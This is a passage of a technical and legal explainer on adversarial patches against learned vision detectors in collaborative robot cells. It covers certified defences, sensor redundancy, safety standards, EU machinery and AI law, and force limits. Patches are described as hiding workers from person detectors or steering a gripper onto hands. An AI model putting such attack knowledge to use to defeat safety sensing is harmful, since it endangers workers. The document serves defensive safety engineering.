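These shares are low partly because many of the objects are tiny. In MS COCO, 44.5% are smaller than the patch, which can cover them completely. The share was higher for large objects, at about 60% for dogs in PASCAL VOC with the patch nearby. An attacker may also be unable to hide an uncertified object, since the proof allows for pixel values that no printer can produce.

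The guarantee covers only attacks that use one patch to make an object disappear, not attacks that change an object's label. If a patch makes the detector report a teddy bear where a person stands, as one of Thys and colleagues' patterns did, the teddy bear's box accounts for the marks and the defence raises no alarm.

It would also have been a poor fit for the card picker. The patch was on the card, the position with the lowest certified shares. The false card on the hand would be a box without marks, which the program accepts. The program would raise an alarm only if the real card still produced enough marks and the false box did not cover them. Xiang and Mittal suggest running a second classifier on every box to catch false objects, but offer no proof for this addition.

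### Covering half of the picture

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) replaced the separate search with repeated runs of the ordinary detector. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it runs the detector twice, covering a different side each time, which makes 120 partly covered pictures. Some lines miss the patch, so one of the two pictures for each of those lines has the patch completely covered, and there it has no effect.

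The program then has to remove duplicates without letting the patch interfere. It discards a box from a partly covered picture only if a box from the full picture covers more than 60% of it. An object is certain to survive this step if, for every patch position, a patch-free picture yields a correctly labelled box b with

0.6 |b| - |b outside the object| > 0

where |b| is the area of the box. If less than 60% of b lies outside the object, any box that covers more than 60% of b must also cover part of the object. The attacker can add false boxes to the full picture, but cannot use them to delete b without marking the object in the process.

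Xiang and colleagues compared both defences on the YOLOR detector, with a patch covering 1% of the image. Average precision without a defence was 94.3% on PASCAL VOC and 70.3% on MS COCO.

| Pictures and defence | Certified, patch far (%) | Near (%) | On object (%) | Average precision without a patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 | 93.0 |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 | 93.2 |
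| VOC, ObjectSeeker with labels guaranteed | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 | 92.9 |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 69.6 |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 | 69.8 |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker with labels guaranteed | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 | 69.3 |

With a different detector, based on the Swin network, the shares with guaranteed labels rose to 68.0%, 55.2% and 22.5% on VOC but fell to 34.9%, 24.8% and 11.7% on COCO. ObjectSeeker's shares seem to be the best certified figures for object detectors so far. Zheng and colleagues still used DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker as their two certified defences in 2025. If the attacker can choose any position, the share for a patch on the object matters most because that is the hardest case.

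ObjectSeeker lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point, but it needs a lot of computation. Even with eight graphics processors and other optimisations, it takes 40 milliseconds per picture. If the available computing power is less than 20 times what the detector itself uses, DetectorGuard certifies more objects. Two patches are harder to defend against than one, and Xiang and colleagues could certify only 5.1% of objects against two patches on the object, each covering 0.5% of the image.

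A defence with a proof can also do worse against ordinary patches than one without. When Zheng and colleagues tested one common attack on YOLOv3, average precision was 69.2% with ObjectSeeker and 87.4% with NutNet. NutNet's precision could fall sharply under a new attack, whereas an object that ObjectSeeker has certified stays protected within the stated limits.

Much of the later work concerns image classifiers instead of detectors. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends guaranteed warnings to images that the classifier mislabels even without a patch. *CertMask* (2025) reduces computation by choosing its set of masks more efficiently. It lists video and patches of unknown size as future work. Both matter for a cobot, which works from video and cannot know a patch's size in advance.

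### One worker over many frames

A certified share of 20% means that the proof succeeds for 20% of the objects in a collection of photographs, not that the defence finds a particular worker 20% of the time. A worker might be certified in nearly every frame while standing upright near the camera, and in none while bending behind a machine.

Suppose that the proof would succeed in 20% of the frames that show a worker with a pattern on their chest, and that the camera takes 25 frames a second. In the earlier protective-distance example, the arm had not begun to brake when it met the person if detection came more than 0.32 seconds late, which is 8 frames. One guaranteed detection in those 8 frames is enough to trigger a stop. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one would be

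1 - 0.8^8 = 83%

If all 8 frames shared the same outcome, the figure would be 20%. For a walking person it is probably somewhere in between, and for one standing still it is closer to 20%. In the other frames the defence may still detect the worker, but this is not guaranteed.

The largest physical patch that a certificate covers also depends on the worker's distance from the camera. If the camera's view is 4 metres wide and 3 metres high at that distance, a 1% certificate covers a square patch up to about 35 centimetres wide, which is smaller than the 40-centimetre patch that Thys and colleagues printed. At half the distance, a 35-centimetre patch fills 4% of the picture, and the certificate no longer applies.

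The robot can't check whether the current frame is certified, because the calculation needs a clean picture with the correct boxes marked. *MRCert* (2026) works towards certification after deployment, for images that already contain a patch. For now, an engineer could photograph workers throughout the cell, mark them by hand and calculate where the guarantee holds. The result would describe the cell better than an average over photographs of everyday objects such as dogs and bicycles, but it would cover only the people, clothes and positions in the engineer's photographs.

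### What an alarm should do, and what it costs

When DetectorGuard raises an alarm, it returns no boxes. A robot program that interprets "no boxes" as "nobody here" would speed up just when an attack may be hiding a person. The program should instead treat an alarm as a person at an unknown distance and trigger a protective stop, and someone should inspect the cell before the robot restarts. For a robot that only has to stop, an alarm is nearly as useful as a correct detection. The card picker needs the card's true position, so an alarm can prevent a bad grip but cannot help it pick up the card.

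False alarms make this rule expensive. Suppose the program checks ten pictures a second, about what DetectorGuard managed on one graphics processor, and each stop costs only five seconds. If false alarms occur independently at the rates measured with YOLOv4, the losses are:

| False alarms per picture | If one alarm stops the robot | If it takes three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | A stop after every 6.3 seconds of work, 44% of time lost | A stop after every 6.9 hours of work, 0.02% lost |
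| 4.0% | A stop after every 2.5 seconds of work, 67% of time lost | A stop after every 27 minutes of work, 0.3% lost |

Waiting for three alarms solves the production problem in theory but weakens the protection. It delays the stop by 0.2 seconds, during which the person and the arm in the earlier example move 52 centimetres closer together. The guarantee for a single picture is also no longer enough, because the attacker only has to prevent one alarm in every three.

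The false alarms would also be correlated from frame to frame. A coat on a hook that sets off the alarm once will probably do so in every frame, keeping the robot stopped until somebody moves the coat. The measured rates come from varied photographs, so a fixed camera in a tidy cell might produce hardly any false alarms or a constant one. ObjectSeeker has no alarm, but a false "person" box would stop the robot in the same way.

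The defence's computing time adds to the protective distance. On one processor, DetectorGuard takes about 0.05 seconds longer than the detector alone. At a combined speed of 2.6 metres a second, this delay adds 13 centimetres.

### Checking the camera against another sensor

A second sensor helps if the pattern does not affect it. The chance that both miss a person is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(other sensor misses, given that the camera misses)

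The number of sensors matters less than whether they fail for the same reasons. Suppose a patch makes the camera miss a person 80% of the time (all rates here are invented). If a laser scanner misses people 0.1% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the patch, both sensors miss in 0.08% of cases. If the second sensor is instead a camera beside the first, running the same model, it might repeat 95% of the first camera's misses, and both would then miss in 76% of cases.

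A second camera is more useful if it views the scene from a very different angle, where the patch is out of view or strongly tilted. Schack and colleagues' patch lost much of its effect at 60 degrees. A second, different detector also helps, because many patches transfer poorly between models, but an attacker who has both models can compute one patch against both.

A pattern printed on a shirt does not affect radar or lidar (including laser scanners), so either should still detect the person. A depth camera can also detect them if a simple program checks for anything that differs from the empty scene. But if one neural network receives both the colour and depth images, the pattern may still cause errors through the colour image.

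Different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a scanner, can still fail together. A stack of boxes may block the view of both, or a patch may hide a person's upper body from the camera while a scanner at shin height misses an arm reaching in above it. Both sensors may also depend on the same computer or network switch.

The rule that combines the sensors can also remove the benefit of their independence. A patch has to hide a person from both sensors if either one can stop the robot, but only from the camera if the robot stops only when both detect a person. The same problem arises if the camera's detector decides which of the other sensor's readings to ignore, as PROTECT's detector might do with driverless carts.

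These conclusions follow from how the sensors work, but the experiments on the certified defences did not test them. Xiang and Mittal took their street scenes from a dataset that also contains lidar data, but used only the camera images.

Lidar and radar offer little help against the card attack, because they cannot distinguish a business card from the fingers around it. A hand-detection filter addresses that problem more directly. The gripper could provide a further check that does not depend on images. A card is less than a millimetre thick, so if the gripper meets resistance while its fingers are still a centimetre apart, it is probably holding something else and should open. This check works only after contact, so the gripper would have to close gently until the check had passed.

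## What safety standards and law require

A cell that combines the card picker with the virtual fence has two learned detectors. One finds parts and guides the gripper. The other finds people, and slows or stops the arm when somebody comes near. Standards and law treat them differently. Few of the rules mention attacks on a vision model, and the EU provision that does so explicitly, Article 15 of the AI Act, will not apply directly to machinery.

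Safety standards are voluntary, but following them can have legal effect. In the EU, a manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially listed) is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. It therefore matters whether the standards cover adversarial patches.

### The arm and the finished cell

ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, has two parts, both revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the arm as the manufacturer sells it. Part 2 covers the finished cell, after an integrator has added the gripper, the cameras, the workpieces and the program. Both detectors fall under Part 2, so a certificate for the arm covers neither.

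Neither part uses the term "collaborative robot". ISO explains that only an application can be collaborative, because the danger depends on the whole installation. Most of ISO/TS 15066 is now in Part 2. A normative annex, which is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard, covers how to calculate the protective distance. An informative annex gives limits for force and pressure on the body as guidance, but the standard also has a clause on verifying the limits chosen for a cell.

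The 2025 edition is the first to include cybersecurity requirements, and it covers cybersecurity only to the extent that it affects safety. In each part, the design clause on cybersecurity takes up less than a page. Part 2 lists other standards that an integrator must also apply, including ISO 13849-1 for control systems and IEC 61496-1 for devices that sense people. The list does not include IEC 62443, the main series on the security of industrial control networks.

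The standard also applies only where the public has no access, so it would not cover the card picker shown to trade-fair visitors, though it would cover the same arm taking parts from trained workers in a factory.

### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e, the highest. Each level corresponds to a range for the average rate of dangerous failures, such as one to three per million hours at level c and 0.1 to one per million hours at level d. The standard also sets requirements for system structure, self-tests and software development.

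To find the level a function needs, an engineer can answer three questions:

- Would the injury be slight or serious?
- Are people exposed to the hazard rarely or often?
- Could they avoid it?

In the example cell, a pinch that heals, frequent exposure and little chance of avoidance lead to level c. If the gripper holds a blade, the injury becomes serious and the level rises to e, even though exposure and the chance of avoidance stay the same. None of the three questions is about whether someone might want to cause the injury.

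These performance levels apply to the person detector, because slowing the arm near people is a safety function. The gripper detector needs no performance level as long as other functions keep its errors from hurting anyone. If an integrator relies on it to keep the gripper away from fingers, it also performs a safety function and needs its own performance level.

### Why a failure rate does not cover an attacker

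A dangerous failure rate describes events such as a relay that sticks or a memory chip that breaks. At the highest rate allowed for level d, a cell that runs 2,000 hours a year would have one such failure every 500 years on average.

Suppose a worker in a patterned vest approaches the arm ten times in an eight-hour shift, and the pattern hides them in a quarter of these approaches. The arm fails to slow down 2.5 times a shift, or about 0.3 times an hour. This is roughly 300,000 times the upper limit of level d, although every component works as designed.

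Random faults are rare and unrelated to when somebody needs protection, whereas a patch causes its error just when a person is near the arm and repeats it whenever the same conditions return. Measures that reduce random faults don't help much against patches. A self-test that sends a stored picture through the detector will pass, since the detector still recognises ordinary people. A second computer that runs the same detector will repeat the error.

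A patch is more like a design error than a worn part. Standards address design errors through specifications, reviews and tests because nobody can assign them a meaningful failure rate. This works when engineers can specify what the software should do and check that it does so. They can easily specify that a learned detector must find every person, but they can't test it on every shirt a person might wear.

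Even without an attacker, a performance level does not measure how accurately a detector recognises people. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues judged that their system needed level c. It missed 8.5% of the cases in which somebody was in the stop zone, and better hardware would not have changed that figure.

### Cameras with a safety rating

Some camera-based devices have a performance level. Pilz's SafetyEYE, an overhead unit with three cameras, reached level d. SICK's safeVisionary2, which measures distance by timing reflected light, has level c. Both check whether something occupies an engineer-defined zone, and neither needs a learned model to recognise it as a person. A pattern on a shirt therefore does little to get past them, because the wearer still takes up space.

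IEC 61496, the series on sensing devices, follows the same approach. Its specifications for camera devices cover those that compare the view with a known pattern and those that measure distance by stereo vision, and a learned classifier does neither. The obstacles that Kurzidem and colleagues described in 2026 suggest that few certified cells, if any, rely on a learned person detector alone to trigger the stop.

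A learned model can safely assist a rated sensor if it only adds stops. A model that decides which of the sensor's warnings to ignore, as PROTECT's detector might do with driverless carts, needs more care. Safety engineers call the temporary suspension of a protective function "muting", and ISO 10218-2 has a clause on it. A model that decides when to mute a scanner therefore performs a safety function, even if the supplier describes it as a way to avoid unnecessary stops.

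ISO and IEC have started to address AI directly in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which sorts AI by how it is used. The person detector would be in the most demanding group, where AI makes decisions within a safety function. The gripper detector would be in a group for AI that is outside the safety functions but can affect how often they have to act. A patch on a part has this effect because it causes more wrong movements, and so more contacts for the force limit to handle.

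The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can fully cover the first. The second needs additional methods to show that it is safe enough, and no such methods are known for the third. A neural network detector is at best in the second class. There is no settled view on which additional methods to use for patches, but the certified defences described earlier are one candidate. Technical reports give only guidance, but a planned follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

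### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, new machines fall under a 2006 directive, which does not mention malicious attempts. Machines already placed on the market under the directive may still be sold after that date.

Two of the regulation's requirements concern attackers. Section 1.1.9 of Annex III, "Protection against corruption", covers connections to other devices, the hardware that carries signals, and the software and data that safety depends on. The manufacturer must protect these against accidental and intentional corruption, and the machine must record evidence of any intervention in its software. If an intruder on the network lowers the person detector's sensitivity or replaces its file, the machine should therefore resist the change and record it.

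A patch changes none of this, so there is no intervention to record. The camera has recorded the scene accurately, which weakens the argument that the picture is corrupted safety data.

Section 1.2.1 is broader. It requires control systems to withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation", where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. A patch on a vest is an external influence, and a saboteur who supplies the vest is a third party, but it is unclear whether a manufacturer could reasonably foresee the attack. This was easier to deny before Jia and colleagues published the card attack in 2022. An integrator who uses a learned person detector in 2027 would find it hard to call such attacks unforeseeable, although nobody has tested the hiding attack on a complete cell.

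Other provisions could apply when a worker wears a pattern to keep the robot from slowing down. The worker may not count as a third party, but the manufacturer must also take into account misuse resulting from "readily predictable human behaviour". Protective devices must not be easy to bypass. They must also either remain fully effective or give a stop command, and a detector that fails to detect the worker and lets the arm continue does neither.

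If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective fully, the regulation requires only that the design come as close to it as possible. A manufacturer would struggle to justify relying on this exception for a learned person detector, because a laser scanner can already detect people without being misled by a print. The exception is easier to justify for the gripper detector, since a scanner cannot tell a card from a finger.

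In January 2026, industry groups asked the European Commission to postpone some of the cybersecurity provisions. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argues that section 1.1.9 and the rule on logging software versions are unclear and that the relevant standards will be ready too late. It does not name the clause on malicious attempts. The EU's July 2026 amendment did not change the starting date.

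### What counts as self-evolving

The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The European Parliament's summary lists them among six categories for which such an assessment is compulsory. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", as Cristal Standards (2025) points out, so it is unclear whether a person detector falls into this category. Most detectors in this field are trained once and then left unchanged, so they are self-evolving only if the term covers learning during development as well as learning in use.

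The regulation's wording partly supports the narrower meaning. It refers to the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after sale and to its learning phase, neither of which applies to a detector with fixed parameters. It also lists ordinary safety software separately from self-evolving components. But the phrase "partially self-evolving" and the reference to machine learning could support a wider meaning, and an authority might prefer one that requires an outside assessor to assess all learned safety components.

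| Question about a person detector with fixed parameters | If only learning in use counts | If any trained network counts |
|---|---|---|
| Category under the Machinery Regulation | Device that detects the presence of persons | Self-evolving safety component |
| Must an outside body assess it? | Not if harmonised standards cover it fully and the manufacturer follows them | Yes |
| Is it high-risk under the AI Act? | Uncertain | Yes |

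The distinction has little to do with vulnerability to patches. A detector that never changes is easier to attack, because an attacker can keep using a stolen copy of its file. Yet on the narrow reading, such a detector could avoid the stricter assessment.

### Joining hazard analysis and threat analysis

In a hazard analysis, engineers identify how the machine could injure someone, estimate how severe and how likely the injury is, and add protection until the remaining risk is acceptable. A threat analysis identifies what an attacker could reach, how, and with what skill and effort. If separate teams carry out the two analyses, each can overlook an adversarial patch. The safety team may assume that detection errors are accidents, and the security team may check the network without considering what is printed on a vest.

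*Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) reviews ways of coordinating safety and security and lists procedural and technical problems that remain open. For the example cell, the hazardous event can link the safety and security analyses. An accident and an attack that lead to the same event could cause the same injury, and often the same safeguard helps against both.

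| Hazardous event | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Safeguard against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper closes on a hand | The detector takes fingers for a part | A marked part moves the detected position | A weak gripper that opens when it meets unexpected resistance |
| The arm keeps its speed beside a person | Unfamiliar clothing hides the person | A pattern on a vest hides the person | A laser scanner that can stop the arm by itself |
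| The arm presses harder than planned | A technician enters the wrong force limit | An intruder changes the force limit | Settings that somebody must confirm at the robot |

An analyst can estimate from past operation how often a technician enters a wrong value, but not how often somebody will bring a patch, because the first attack may come after years without one. For attacks, the analyst has to estimate how much access, skill and time one would take. That estimate can change suddenly if somebody publishes the detector's model file.

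Safety and security can also conflict. Stopping the arm whenever the camera image is doubtful protects people, but it also lets anyone halt production by showing the camera a printed image. A software update that closes a security hole may also change a component that has already passed its safety assessment. Retraining the person detector to resist patches creates the same problem, because the new version could miss people the old one detected.

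EN 50742, a European standard in preparation, attempts a link of this kind. The standard was in its final vote in October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, a guide from a company that sells safety software. The manufacturer first identifies the software, connections and data on which safety functions depend, then rates how exposed the machine is, how capable an attacker would have to be and how much time they would have. These ratings and the severity of the possible injury determine the required security level, from 0 to 3.

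The method in EN 50742 could include adversarial patches, but *Safety of machinery*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, lists the standard's scope as software, data, and hardware components that can transmit signals or data. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) quotes a note that the standard does not cover the safety of control systems. A manufacturer could therefore follow EN 50742 without considering what is in front of the camera.

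The levels also suit network attacks better than patches. Level 0 is for completely isolated networks, where an intruder has no way in. Disconnecting the example cell from the factory network would lower its required level, but the camera could still see a patterned vest. Exposure to patches depends on who can choose the clothes, parts and posters in view.

Manufacturers may use the IEC 62443 series instead of the new standard's own method. The series divides a control network into zones and controls the connections between them. It defines four security levels, which range from protection against casual misuse to protection against attackers with sophisticated methods and large resources. In the example cell, the safety controller could be in one zone and the two vision computers in another, with a restricted, monitored connection between them. This would help protect the detectors' files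 and thresholds, but it would not stop someone from placing an adversarial patch in the camera's view.

### The AI Act after July 2026

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err. A printed patch is one such input. The article clearly makes the manufacturer responsible for addressing attacks on the model itself, while the Machinery Regulation is less clear on this point.

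The article covers only high-risk systems. In machinery, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component or the machine itself, and if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The meaning of "self-evolving" therefore matters for this article as well as for the Machinery Regulation. If the person detector can avoid outside assessment under the regulation, it may not be high-risk, and the rule on adversarial examples may not apply to it.

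The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It left the wording of Article 15 unchanged but moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly, and Article 15 is not one of them (Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* also describes the move as exempting machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations.

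The Commission must reintroduce those obligations through the Machinery Regulation. It must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery that reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including the section that contains Article 15. It must also reflect the duties to manage quality, keep logs, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, a year after the AI Act's duties for such products were originally due to start.

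Between January 2027 and August 2028, a new robot cell with a learned person detector may therefore have to comply with the clause on malicious attempts without being subject to any binding rule that mentions adversarial examples. The eventual rule could "reflect" Article 15 by copying its list of attacks or by setting a general requirement for robustness, and the second would leave more to the standards.

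The Omnibus may also affect the gripper detector. AI used only for purposes such as automation, convenience or quality control does not count as a safety component. But it does count, whatever the manufacturer intended, if its failure would endanger health and safety. An integrator would naturally describe the card picker's detector as automation, yet its errors moved the gripper onto hands. The detector would probably remain outside the definition with a soft, weak gripper, but could fall within it with a strong gripper or a sharp part. Even then, it would be high-risk only if the condition on outside assessment also applied.

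### The United States

The United States has no close equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. OSHA, the federal agency for workplace safety, has no specific standard for robots and relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines. Employers also have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. It is unclear whether a printed adversarial patch counts as a recognised hazard.

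The US robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is based on the two parts of ISO 10218. It adopts the term "collaborative application" and includes the new cybersecurity requirements, according to Wiley Industry News' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (2025). Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or local rule requires it, but the standard can serve as evidence of what the industry considers safe.

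### What force and speed limits still guarantee

If a patch misleads both detectors in the example cell, the arm's limits on position, speed and force still apply, because they do not depend on the cameras. This assumes that nobody has altered the settings.

How much protection these limits give depends on which part of the body the arm hits. ISO/TS 15066 models a brief collision as a moving mass that compresses a spring. If the person's body part can move freely, the highest permitted speed is

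v = F / √(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

Here F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, m_R is the effective moving mass of the robot with its load, and m_H is the effective mass of the body part. For a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms, the values in the specification give these results:

| Body part | Effective mass (kg) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Permitted brief force (N) | Highest speed (m/s) |
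|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.6 | 75 | 280 | 1.36 |
| Forearm | 2 | 40 | 320 | 1.24 |
| Chest | 40 | 25 | 280 | 0.63 |
| Face | 4.4 | 75 | None permitted | None |

A hand is light and moves out of the way, so it tolerates a faster arm than the chest does. An integrator who expects the arm to touch only hands might set a speed limit of 1.36 metres a second. If a patch then turns the arm towards somebody's chest, the same formula gives a force of about 610 newtons, more than twice the force limit, even though the arm stays within its speed limit.

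If vision may be wrong, an integrator who relies on force limiting has to consider everywhere the arm can reach, not only its normal path. The arm has to move slowly enough to be safe for the most sensitive body part within reach. Where it could reach a face, position limits should keep it below head height, or a separate sensor should stop it before contact. These measures make the cell slower than it could be if the integrator trusted the camera.

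The force limit is also based on blunt contact. Pressure is force divided by area, so 50 newtons on a rubber pad of 2 square centimetres is 25 newtons per square centimetre. The same force on a blade edge 20 millimetres long and 0.1 millimetres wide acts on only 0.02 square centimetres, which is 2,500 newtons per square centimetre. The specification's limits for a hand are roughly 200 to 300, depending on the spot, and they cover pain from pressure, not cuts. The arm's force sensors cannot distinguish the pad from the blade, because the force is 50 newtons in both cases.

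The Machinery Regulation forbids sharp edges on accessible parts only "insofar as their purpose allows", so it does not rule out a knife blade. Limiting the arm's force does not prevent a hot part from burning somebody or an open container from spilling, and limiting its speed gives people more time to move away but does not make the load harmless. A cell with a knife, like the one in Huang and colleagues' test, therefore needs a guard around the blade or a safety-rated sensor that stops the arm before anyone is within reach.
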